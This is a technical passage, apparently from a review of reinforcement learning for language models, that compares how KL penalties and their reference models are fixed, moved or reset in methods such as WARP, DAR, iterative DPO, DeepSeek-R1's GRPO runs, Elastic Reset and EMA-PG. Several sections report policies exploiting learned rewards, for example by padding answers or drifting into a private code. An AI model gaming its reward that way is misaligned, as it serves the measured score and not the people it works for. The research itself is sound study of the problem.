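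In the experiments, the interpolated models had higher rewards than policies from along the RL runs at the same divergence. Longer RL runs also gave better results at low divergence, provided that the interpolation then used a smaller η. A policy can thus move far from its initial model during training and still end up close to it.

WARP uses η = 0.3 between iterations, and each iteration interpolates towards its own initial model. This slows drift but doesn't limit it. If every iteration moved the weights by the same vector δ, the initial model would advance by 0.3δ each time and reach 1.5δ after five iterations. Interpolating towards the original SFT model every time would keep it below 0.3δ/0.7 ≈ 0.43δ, however many iterations followed. WARP also offers interpolation towards the SFT model at the end, which lets a developer choose the final divergence after training.

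Ramé and colleagues ran five iterations and compared the resulting models with three Mistral models. A score of 0.5 means the Gemma model's answers were slightly better on average, and 1 means better.

| Gemma 7B version | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving anchor only | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 iteration | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
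| WARP, 3 iterations | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 5 iterations | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

REINFORCE with only a moving anchor did about as well as Gemma 1.1, the model tuned with J-BOND. One full iteration of WARP added 0.05 to 0.07 points, so merging and interpolation improved on the anchor alone. After the third iteration, the comparison scores stopped improving, although the trade-off between learned reward and divergence kept improving slightly. This could be an early sign of over-optimisation, but the differences are too small to tell.

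General abilities did not decline. After three iterations, WARP scored 66.8 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 57.6 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, while Gemma 1.1 scored 55.6 and 56.4. Ramé and colleagues confirm that optimising the reward can make answers less varied. They also warn that their reward model is accurate only at low divergence, and they had no stronger model to check it with. WARP later did poorly on search tasks in *EMA Policy Gradient*, so its success with conversation may not carry over to other kinds of training.

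### Two penalties in DAR

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the starting model π₀ as a permanent second reference. Their method DAR (dual-regularized advantage regression) maximises

E[A(x, y)] − β [ α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

where π_t is the current policy at the start of the update and α divides the penalty between the two references. The advantage A is the reward minus the current policy's average reward for the same prompt. The exact solution is

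π_(t+1) ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β)

so the two references act like a single one that averages their log-probabilities. This is the two-penalty solution from before with a fixed pull of κ = αβ. In most of the experiments α is 0.1 and β is 0.05. With a fixed reward, repeated exact updates would then approach the same policy as a frozen reference with a penalty of 0.005, getting halfway there in about seven updates.

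To approximate this solution, DAR samples four answers per prompt from π_t and trains the policy to imitate them, each with the weight

(π₀(y|x) / π_t(y|x))^α · exp(A/β)

If an answer has become 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model, its weight falls to 63% at α = 0.1 and to 10% at α = 0.5.

DAR makes two adjustments that loosen its link with the theory. It divides the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch, so the effective fixed pull is αβ times that standard deviation. If the scores become more alike during training, the pull weakens. DAR also caps each weight at 20. At β = 0.05, an answer one standard deviation above average would otherwise get a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Most answers therefore have a weight of either 20 or nearly zero, and training comes close to simple imitation of the above-average ones.

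### How DAR compares

He et al. first tuned Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, with larger Qwen models scoring the answers. They then used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.1 to compare the tuned models' answers with those of the starting models. In a separate test, they tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct using a reward model trained on human preferences, and measured the tuned model's length-controlled win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The baselines were PPO, RLOO (a version of REINFORCE) and GRPO, which replaces PPO's value network with comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

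| Method | Qwen2-7B, average of three tasks | Qwen2.5-7B, average of three tasks | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.8% | 65.0% | – |
| RLOO | 83.5% | 76.7% | 52.3% |
| GRPO | 85.2% | 75.2% | 50.5% |
| DAR | 92.4% | 82.6% | 54.2% |

DAR had the highest average in each test. For Qwen2-7B, much of its lead came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% of its comparisons and GRPO won 83.0%. On harmlessness, DAR led by only 85.8% to 85.5%. The AlpacaEval test used a much stronger fixed pull (α = β = 0.5), which may partly explain the small gain over the starting model.

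These results don't isolate the effect of the two penalties, because DAR also replaces RL with weighted imitation. To isolate it, He and colleagues also added both penalties to PPO. On the helpfulness task, this raised the win rate over the starting model from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% when they also kept PPO's usual limit on the size of each update. They argue that ordinary PPO confines the policy to a region close to both the starting model and the current policy, and that this region shrinks as the two move apart, whereas a combined penalty lets the policy move further from one in order to stay closer to the other.

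A weaker fixed pull could explain part of this gain. Ordinary PPO used a penalty of 0.03, and the search for its best penalty went no lower than 0.01, while the fixed pulls in the two modified versions were only 0.006 and 0.009. The searches for RLOO and GRPO included frozen penalties as weak as 0.005 and 0.001, so a weak pull alone probably doesn't explain DAR's lead over those two methods.

### The evidence for a bound on drift

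The fourth prediction was that a pull towards a fixed reference limits drift, almost regardless of how far the moving reference lags. J-BOND supports the underlying contrast between fixed and moving references. Without a fixed pull, its policy kept drifting, and stronger penalties towards the moving anchor only slowed the drift. In the REINFORCE runs, which used a frozen reference, policies trained with a stronger penalty diverged less but reached a lower final reward.

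The most direct evidence comes from varying α in DAR with β fixed at 0.05. As α fell, the answers improved but grew longer. At α = 0, where the only remaining penalty was for moving away from the current policy, the model exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never reached an end marker. A small fixed penalty of α = 0.1 prevented this for the length of these runs.

This shows that the fixed pull restrains over-optimisation, but not that drift levels off. He and colleagues plot reward against divergence, and DAR performs better, but they measure divergence as the weighted average from DAR's objective. If a policy is at a divergence of 20 from the starting model and 0.1 from the current policy, the average at α = 0.1 is only 2.1. The plot therefore makes DAR's drift look much smaller than it is, and DAR's advantage over methods with one frozen reference may not hold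 at equal drift.

The lag part of the prediction remains untested. In DAR, π_t is always the policy that generated the latest batch of answers, and each batch is used for four gradient steps, so the average lag is 1.5 steps. A proper test would hold αβ constant, vary how often π_t is replaced, and track divergence from the starting model until it stopped growing.

Two penalties do not guarantee stable training either. When He and colleagues optimised the same objective with ordinary policy gradients and no cap on the weights, the reward rose and then collapsed. PPO with both penalties varied widely between random seeds. Reversing the order of the KL divergence from the current policy, to match PPO, made training steadier but lowered the final reward. DAR's stability therefore seems to depend at least as much on its capped, weighted imitation as on its choice of references.

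## Replacing the reference in iterative DPO and long RL runs

DAR changes its second reference after every batch. A developer can instead train for hundreds or thousands of steps and then replace the whole reference with the resulting model. Iterative DPO can do this between rounds of data collection. Some developers of reasoning models do it during long RL runs in which a program checks the answers.

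### Rounds of DPO

In iterative DPO, the current model writes new answers, a judge ranks them, DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. The developer chooses which model each round starts training from and which model is the reference. If the reward is fixed and the starting model π₀ is always the reference, the exact solution is the same in every round, π₀ · exp(r/β), even if training continues from the last model. Later rounds help only by supplying fresh comparisons. If each round's result becomes the next reference, n rounds weaken the effective penalty to β/n, as with any other hard update.

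In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model judge its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example conversations and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and graded each three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair for DPO, with β = 0.1. Each round started from the previous round's model, which in standard DPO also serves as the reference.

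| Round | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Average answer length (characters) | GSM8K | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 60.3 | 78.7% |
| 2 | DPO on 3,964 pairs | 15.4% | 1,552 | 59.3 | 80.4% |
| 3 | DPO on 6,942 pairs | 20.4% | 2,552 | 57.7 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long. The win rates are not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain part of the gain. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred answers from the later rounds. The model became a slightly better judge, but its scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests fell. ARC-Challenge dropped from 57.5 to 53.1 and Natural Questions from 35.5 to 31.9, while MMLU stayed at about 69.

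Yuan and colleagues used DPO only in the second and third rounds. With a fixed reward, two rounds of exact optimisation at β = 0.1 would be equivalent to one at β = 0.05, and neither model that Liu, Liu and Cohan tested with a frozen reference degenerated at that value. The answers therefore more likely grew longer because the judge favours long answers than because the reference changed. But three rounds in a single setting aren't enough to separate the two causes.

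### When the reward moves too

A model that grades itself changes its reward every time it changes its policy. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model π_t, and π_t is also the reference. If training fits these rewards exactly with a penalty of β, the next policy is

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · exp(log π_t / β) = π_t^(1 + 1/β)

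After n rounds, the policy is proportional to π₀ raised to the power (1 + 1/β)^n. At β = 1 the exponent doubles every round, so a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4. Variety disappears much faster than under a fixed reward, and the policy converges on the answer to which the starting model gave the highest probability.

A frozen reference doesn't always prevent this. If π₀ stays the reference while the reward still comes from the latest model, an exponent of a becomes 1 + a/β in the next round. At β = 2, the exponents are 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, so the split never goes beyond 69–31. With a moving reference at the same β, it reaches 96–4 after five rounds. At β = 1 or below, the exponent grows without limit even with the frozen reference, because the penalty is too weak to offset the growing reward.

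The grades in Yuan and colleagues' experiment can't exceed 5, so they can't grow without limit like this, but a bias in the grading can still carry over from one round to the next.

### Diminishing returns

Wolf and colleagues ran iterated RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a separate reward model that they retrained in each round on preferences for 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation became milder over successive rounds because the reward models improved, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

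SPPO's win rate also peaked in its third round, and WARP's comparison scores stopped improving after its third iteration. The match is probably a coincidence, since these methods move the policy by very different amounts per round. Still, all three cases suggest that most of the benefit comes early and that a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

Wolf and colleagues also warn that a policy carried over between rounds may lose so much entropy that it has little to learn from in later rounds. In the self-play runs by Tang and colleagues, a penalty for diverging from the starting model helped keep answers varied.

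### DeepSeek-R1's fixed schedule

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with GRPO. The first, R1-Zero, started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. Programs computed its rewards by checking whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. Training ran for 10,400 gradient steps with β = 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. The reference changed 25 times before the run ended, and it lagged the policy by about 200 steps on average.

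R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of this gain came in a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. DeepSeek says it replaced the reference because a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and periodic updates balance exploration against stability. It also used the 400-step interval for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and for the first RL stage of R1, so these runs don't show how much the interval matters.

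In theory, updating the reference hardly changes the optimal policy. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.001, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^1000. Even if the starting model solved a problem only once in a million attempts, the optimal policy under the first reference would practically always solve it. Later references also leave the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from the path that training takes, as in the summarisation runs by Ackermann and colleagues.

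The way GRPO computes advantages suggests one reason an old reference could slow training. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers to a question from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If all 16 answers are correct, every advantage is zero and only the penalty still acts on the policy. This happens on more questions as the model improves, so the penalty's share of the gradient grows although β stays the same. Replacing the reference removes the penalty's pull on the policy for a while.

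The penalty can also discourage long answers, because PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token. At β = 0.001, a 10,000-token answer with an average divergence of 0.05 per token would lose 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek avoided this by putting the penalty directly in the loss.

### Resets when training stalls

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) replaced the reference only when validation scores fell or levelled off, sometimes together with a sudden rise in the measured KL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), but they found that it could still come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. To fix this, they used a *hard reset*, which copies a recent policy into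 the reference and clears the optimiser's state.

| Run | Change at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | Answers suddenly grew longer, repeating themselves without ending |
| 4–5 | Added a penalty for answers that don't end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, then gains levelled off |
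| 6–7 | Two hard resets, 32 answers per question instead of 16 | Scores and answer length rose again |
| 8 | Doubled the length limit, back to 16 answers | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

Run 2 gives the best evidence for the reset because the other settings stayed the same. When the NVIDIA researchers simply extended Run 1, its validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. In Runs 6 and 7, the larger number of answers could explain the improvement just as well as the resets.

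Even Run 2 doesn't show that the new reference helped, because every hard reset also cleared the optimiser state. Adam-type optimisers divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. After a burst of large gradients, this average stays high for many steps and keeps the updates small. Clearing it restores the normal step size, which could revive training without any change of reference. An experiment that resets only the reference or only the optimiser state would separate their effects.

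A sudden rise in the measured KL is also hard to interpret. Like DeepSeek, the NVIDIA researchers estimate it from samples with the formula

ρ − log ρ − 1

where ρ is the reference's probability for the sampled text divided by the policy's. The average over many samples is correct, but single samples can distort it. Text that the policy finds 1,000 times as likely as the reference does adds 5.9 to the sum, while text that the reference finds 1,000 times as likely adds 992. A few unusual samples can therefore produce a spike when the policy has hardly moved. A reset sets ρ to 1 and the estimate to zero in either case.

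The researchers tested several other parts of the recipe separately. Under plain GRPO without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. The drop was smaller with each of three changes: a penalty of 0.0001, a looser upper limit on how fast unlikely tokens can gain probability, and a bonus that switched on when entropy fell too far. Sampling more randomly, at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.6, also made training more stable. So there is direct evidence that a weak penalty preserves variety, but not that resetting its reference does.

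Over all eight runs, the model gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came just from better formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

### Sending the policy back

A developer can also reduce the penalty by moving the policy towards a fixed reference. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) keep a moving average of the policy's weights that the loss doesn't use. At long intervals, they replace the policy with this average, then reset the average to the starting model. In actor-critic training, the value network keeps its weights, so the policy can relearn quickly.

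They first tried this on a translation game. One model translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the first model can drift from good English into a private code. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, after 50,000 updates with two resets.

| Method | French to German | French to English |
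|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE with Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the model's English as good as it was before training, with almost no loss in task performance. The KL penalty was much less effective, at least at the strength tested.

In a larger test, Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions, using a reward model trained on votes from the website Stack Exchange. With the same β of 0.02, the average learned reward rose by 0.96 with Elastic Reset and by 0.81 with PPO. The share of programming problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 11.0% to 7.8% with PPO but stayed at 11.0% with Elastic Reset. The researchers had no gold reward model, so they couldn't rule out over-optimisation, but the programming test at least shows that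 the resets protected an ability that training without them damaged.

They also tested the two halves of the reset separately, on a task of completing film reviews as positively as possible. Never restoring the average to the starting model worked better at low rewards, sending the policy all the way back to the starting model worked better at high rewards, and the full method beat both. The benefit from restoring the average is puzzling. With τ = 0.005 the average has a lag of 199 steps, and the resets came about 22,000 updates apart. If the average changed at every update, it would retain practically nothing of the starting model by the next reset, so restoring it would make no difference. Either the average changed less often than that, or the difference between the full method and the version that never restored the average was noise.

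Elastic Reset and replacing the reference both shrink the penalized distance between the policy and the reference. Replacing the reference permanently exempts the earlier drift from the penalty, while Elastic Reset undoes part of that drift and the policy keeps whatever it can quickly relearn.

### The dispute over dropping the penalty

If a penalty must be relaxed repeatedly for training to continue, a developer may prefer to drop it. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers dropped it to speed up improvement. Lambert also shows a run on the open model OLMo 2 7B with β, the penalty's weight, set to zero. The reward rose for about a million answers, while the divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated, with no sign of collapse.

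One argument for dropping the penalty is that RL limits drift without it. Lambert cites *RL's Razor* (2026), in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models trained on their own outputs tend to reach solutions close to the original policy. But they also found that divergence from the original policy predicted almost exactly how much a model forgot, which is a reason to keep measuring drift.

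The NVIDIA researchers reply that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models, which have to change a great deal before they reason well. Their starting model already reasoned well, and a small penalty helped with stability and entropy.

Lambert and colleagues measured the trade-off for agents that work through many steps while developing TMax, a recipe for training models to use a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. Training was stable on tasks of fewer than five turns and became unstable on tasks of more than ten. The main problem in these long tasks is a mismatch between the policy being trained and the slightly different version that generated the data. Newer methods ignore tokens where the two versions disagree too strongly. Replacing the reference policy would not fix this mismatch.

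*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a compromise called CoKL, which penalises changes only among correct answers. Let q be the reference's probability of a correct answer and Z the policy's. With the reference first, the KL divergence splits into three parts:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ Z) + q · KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − q) · KL(π_ref⁻ ‖ π⁻)

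The first part compares the policy's chance of being correct with the reference's, which keeps the policy's success rate close to the reference's. The second compares their distributions over correct answers. The third compares their distributions over wrong answers, which preserves the reference's typical mistakes. CoKL keeps only the second part, without the factor q. Its optimal policy is always correct and divides its probability among correct answers in the same proportions as the reference.

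Repeated exact stages with a 0/1 reward approach this same policy, but CoKL reaches it with a frozen reference. The paper also proves that the full penalty always leaves some probability on wrong answers, though the amount is tiny at the strengths used in long runs. If the reference is right 10% of the time, the best policy under the usual penalty is right more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1, and even closer to 100% at β = 0.001. With the KL divergence reversed, as in the formula above, it is right about 91% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.9% at β = 0.001. The practical appeal of CoKL is therefore that a developer can use a strong penalty to protect variety without limiting accuracy. In experiments with models of several sizes, it balanced learning new tasks and retaining old ones better than existing penalties did.

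A simpler option is to adjust β. The first RLHF work on language models, which Lambert also describes, changed β by up to 2% per update to keep the divergence near a target. Raising this target when training stalls would let the policy move further, as resetting the reference does, but the penalty would still measure divergence from the starting model.

### Why a checkable reward makes drift less dangerous

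A learned reward becomes less reliable as the model drifts, but a program that compares the final answer with the known solution returns the same result however unusual the rest of the text is. In the earlier example with three answers, five stages with a flawed reward model lowered the true reward from 0.09 to 0.06. If a program gives the good answer B a reward of 1 and the others 0, the same five stages raise the true reward to 0.94. The divergence from the starting model is still about 2, but most of it now reflects better answers.

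DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks because they are prone to over-optimisation in long runs. In R1's second RL stage, it added preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. In one documented run, the learned helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. If the reference still changed every 400 steps in this stage, it changed only once while the preference rewards were active.

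But a checker prevents only the faults it tests for. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because neither fault reduced its reward. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance on programming. NVIDIA's third run also produced endless answers, which stopped only after NVIDIA added a penalty for them.

RL on checkable rewards doesn't necessarily do much harm to qualities the reward doesn't measure. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on four models. RL improved task accuracy and changed measures such as safety, factuality and controllability much less than fine-tuning did. This supports the view that RL on checkable rewards causes relatively little drift. However, the comparison didn't include RL on preference rewards, so it doesn't show that the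 checkable reward is the reason.

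## EMA-PG, a target network for the KL penalty

DeepSeek and NVIDIA replaced their references in jumps, hundreds of steps apart or whenever training stalled. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Lunjun Zhang and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto instead move the reference gradually, an idea they take directly from deep Q-learning. Their method, EMA-PG, makes two changes to GRPO. It uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference, and it estimates the KL penalty from many possible next tokens instead of one.

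The reference follows the usual soft update, with τ as the mixing rate. GRPO already keeps a reference in memory, so moving it takes no extra storage. Zhang and Ba update it only every 10 steps, a practice they borrowed from Q-learning code. Unlike a target network, though, the reference supplies no labels. The reward comes from a program that checks the answer.

### The gap between policy and reference

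Let δ be the gap between the policy's weights θ and the reference's weights θ̄. While the gap is small, the KL penalty pulls the policy back with a force of about βFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix from the earlier approximation. Along any one of its eigenvectors, F acts as a single number λ, which is large if the model's outputs are sensitive to changes in that direction. If the reward pushes with a constant gradient g and the learning rate is α, one training step gives

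θ ← θ + α(g − βλδ)

δ ← (1 − τ − αβλ) δ + αg

At each update, the reference's movement reduces the previous gap between the policy and the reference by a fraction τ, the KL penalty reduces it by a fraction αβλ, and the reward adds αg to it.

Each step multiplies any disturbance in the gap by 1 − τ − αβλ. The disturbance dies out if this factor lies between −1 and 1. It can't exceed 1, so the only danger is overshooting in the most sensitive direction, and the stability condition is

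αβλ_max < 2 − τ

With a frozen reference, τ is 0 and the limit is 2. Moving the reference therefore makes the condition slightly stricter, so the condition can't explain why training would become more stable.

The order of the updates matters, as it did for linear Q-learning. The derivation moves the reference towards the policy's old weights, but Zhang and Ba's algorithm updates the policy first and then moves the reference towards the new weights. This order changes the factor to (1 − τ)(1 − αβλ) and the limit to 1 + 1/(1 − τ), slightly more than 2. At τ = 0.01 the two limits are 1.99 and 2.01, so in practice neither differs from the limit for a frozen reference.

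Training may also be far below the stability limit. With the paper's settings of α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, plain gradient descent would become unstable only at an eigenvalue of about two billion. But the experiments used Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If that size were 10⁻⁵, the effective learning rate would be 0.1 and the critical eigenvalue about 20,000.

### How fast the policy drifts

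The same equations give the speed of drift. Under a constant push, the gap settles where it no longer changes, at

δ = αg / (τ + αβλ)

The penalty then cancels a share αβλ/(τ + αβλ) of every step, and the policy keeps moving at a fraction

τ / (τ + αβλ)

of the speed it would have without a penalty. This is the earlier drift formula with c = αβλ, except for a small term that comes from the order of the updates. The fraction is zero only for a frozen reference.

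A mixing rate of 0.01 every 10 steps is close to 0.001 at every step. At that rate, the policy moves at 91% of the speed it would have without the penalty where αβλ is 0.0001, at 50% where it is 0.001 and at 9% where it is 0.01. The moving reference thus mostly slows changes that strongly affect the outputs.

The difference from a frozen reference takes time to appear. The table shows how far the policy gets from its starting weights if the reward alone would move it by one unit per step and αβλ is 0.001.

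| Steps | No penalty | Frozen reference | Moving reference, τ = 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 394 | 408 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 716 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,250 |

After 500 steps, the policy has drifted almost the same distance with either reference, but after 10,000 steps it has drifted five times as far with the moving reference as with the frozen one. The difference appears sooner in more sensitive directions. At αβλ = 0.01, the distance after 500 steps is already 128 with the moving reference, compared with 99 with the frozen one.

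### Results on search and mathematics

In the main experiment, Zhang and Ba trained the 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 to answer questions using a search engine. The model decides when to search, reads the results and continues reasoning. They trained it on two sets of questions and tested it on seven. Some of the seven, including the three in the table, require combining facts from several pages.

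| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4.7% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| GRPO, frozen reference | 29.7% | 27.4% | 12.8% | 31.2% |
| GRPO, moving reference | 34.5% | 27.7% | 19.4% | 34.8% |
| Moving reference and new KL estimator | 45.8% | 40.5% | 34.7% | 42.3% |

The moving reference raised the score on every test, by between 0.3 and 6.6 points. It accounts for 3.6 of the 11.1 points that EMA-PG gained on average, and the other 7.5 came with the new estimator. The paper's headline figure of 35.6% is the relative gain from both changes together. The ICML 2026 abstract of *EMA Policy Gradient* gives 33.3% because it predates a revision of the estimator. The table doesn't include variation between training runs, so the 3.6 points are less certain than the combined gain.

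The mathematics experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 40,000 problems with known answers. The model's average score on six tests was 43.0% before RL, 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with EMA-PG. On OlympiadBench, the score rose from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%, a gain Zhang and Ba attribute to the moving reference. The largest gain over GRPO was 4.6 points on AIME 2024, or between one and two of its 30 problems.

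Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, also improved. RL on checkable rewards often raises single-attempt accuracy without solving more problems over many attempts, because the attempts become too alike. Zhang and Ba suggest that a moving reference reduces this loss of variety. But pass@16 also rises when single attempts get better. If the chance of solving a problem goes from 5% to 6% per attempt, the chance over 16 independent attempts goes from 56% to 63% with no change in variety. Comparing the methods at equal single-attempt accuracy, or measuring variety directly, would give better evidence.

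With the new estimator, a slow mixing rate of τ = 0.01 every 10 steps, which gives a lag of about 995 steps, did better than faster references and a frozen one. An earlier version of the paper recommended rates of 0.05 to 0.1, with lags of about 195 to 95 steps, so the best rate isn't well established. Still, the result agrees with the prediction that a very fast reference would restrain the policy too little.

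Zhang and Ba also found that training all of the model's weights without a KL penalty led to collapse, and that a small penalty was necessary to prevent it. OLMo 2, in the run that Lambert describes, trained without a penalty and did not collapse, so the need for one depends on the model and the task. The collapse that Zhang and Ba saw is evidence for using a penalty but not for moving its reference, since GRPO with a frozen reference also completed training in their experiments.

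### Estimating the penalty from more tokens

At each position, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have over 100,000 entries. The exact KL divergence at that position is a sum over all of them, and storing the probabilities for long answers takes too much memory. Most RL methods therefore estimate the divergence using only the token the model sampled.

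The resulting estimate is noisy. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% under the policy and 50%, 30% and 20% under the reference. The true divergence is 0.04, but the log-ratio for a single sampled token is 0.18, 0 or −0.69, depending on the token.

The *Top-k KL* estimator computes the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens, then samples one of the others and weights it so that the estimate is correct on average. With k = 2 in this example, only one token is left to sample, so the estimate is always 0.04. In the search experiments, k was 32. Dropping the sampled token hardly changed the average score (42.2% against 42.3%), so almost all the benefit comes from the exact part.

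The direction of the divergence mattered more. The reverse of the usual order, KL(π_ref ‖ π), penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to tokens that the reference makes likely, which helps preserve variety. With Top-k estimation, the usual order scored 36.4% and the reversed order 42.3%. The reversed order also kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training. The usual order caught up only after Zhang and Ba added a term that lowers the combined probability of the top k tokens, which also encourages variety.

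GRPO's standard estimator from the previous section is ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference's probability for a single token divided by the policy's. Its average value is correct for KL(π ‖ π_ref), but its average gradient in training is already that of the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is because training differentiates the estimator for a fixed sampled token, which pushes that token's log-probability down with a weight of 1 − ρ. The correct weight for KL(π ‖ π_ref) would be −log ρ.

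So moving from 34.8% to 42.3% didn't require a change of direction, and less noise is the most obvious explanation. However, the 42.3% run used half the learning rate of the others, 5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

The weight 1 − ρ also suggests a possible benefit of a moving reference that the stability condition doesn't cover. If the policy has drifted so far that a sampled token is 1,000 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, the weight is −999, and one such token can dominate an update. A reference that follows the policy keeps ρ closer to 1, so the weights stay smaller. This would make a moving reference most useful with a noisy estimator. Smaller weights can't fully explain its advantage, though, because the moving reference also outperformed a frozen one with Top-k estimation.

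### Penalising tokens or whole answers

WARP, which also uses a moving-average reference, averaged 10.6% on the search tests, far below ordinary GRPO. Zhang and Ba attribute this to how WARP applies the penalty. It subtracts the log-ratio for the whole answer from the reward (*sequence-level KL*), while GRPO and EMA-PG add a separate penalty to the loss for each token (*token-level KL*).

Let ρ_m now stand for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference at token m. In the gradient, the sequence-level penalty gives token n a weight of

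ρ_n + ρ_(n+1) + … + ρ_L

where L is the last token, while the token-level penalty gives it a weight of just ρ_n. If every log-ratio in a 1,000-token answer is 0.01, the first token has a weight of 10 under the sequence-level penalty and 0.01 under the token-level one. Under the first rule, an early token is charged for everything that follows, including differences it had little to do with. Zhang and Ba argue that this adds no benefit when answers are long and rewards are reliable.

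However, only the sequence-level penalty follows the gradient of the objective whose solution is π_ref · exp(r/β). The token-level penalty leaves out the effect of an early choice on how far the policy later diverges from the reference. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B, each with probability 50% under the reference. After B, the reward is always 0.8. After A, the reward is 1 if a certain continuation follows and 0 otherwise, and the reference gives that continuation a probability of 1%. At β = 0.1, both penalties lead the policy to choose the rare continuation more than 99% of the time once it has written A. The sequence-level penalty includes this later divergence when the policy chooses its first token, so the policy begins with B 93% of the time. The token-level penalty doesn't include it, so the policy begins with A 88% of the time.

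The token-level penalty gives a higher expected reward (0.97 against 0.81) and a larger divergence from the reference (4.3 against 0.8). A token-level penalty therefore permits more drift at the same β. This helps when a model must learn something its starting version almost never does, such as using a search engine.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, reached the opposite conclusion about which penalty to use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a frozen reference and compared four ways of applying the penalty. Training was stable when they added the sampled log-ratios to the reward, which is a sequence-level penalty. This method also produced better models than the alternatives, both on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training data. Training was also stable with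 GRPO's estimator in the loss, but the resulting models did less well. Training collapsed when they put the same estimator in the reward.

The fourth option, putting the plain log-ratio in the loss, was unstable at several values of β. Its gradient averages to zero because raising some tokens' probabilities lowers others by the same total, so it adds noise to training without restraining the policy.

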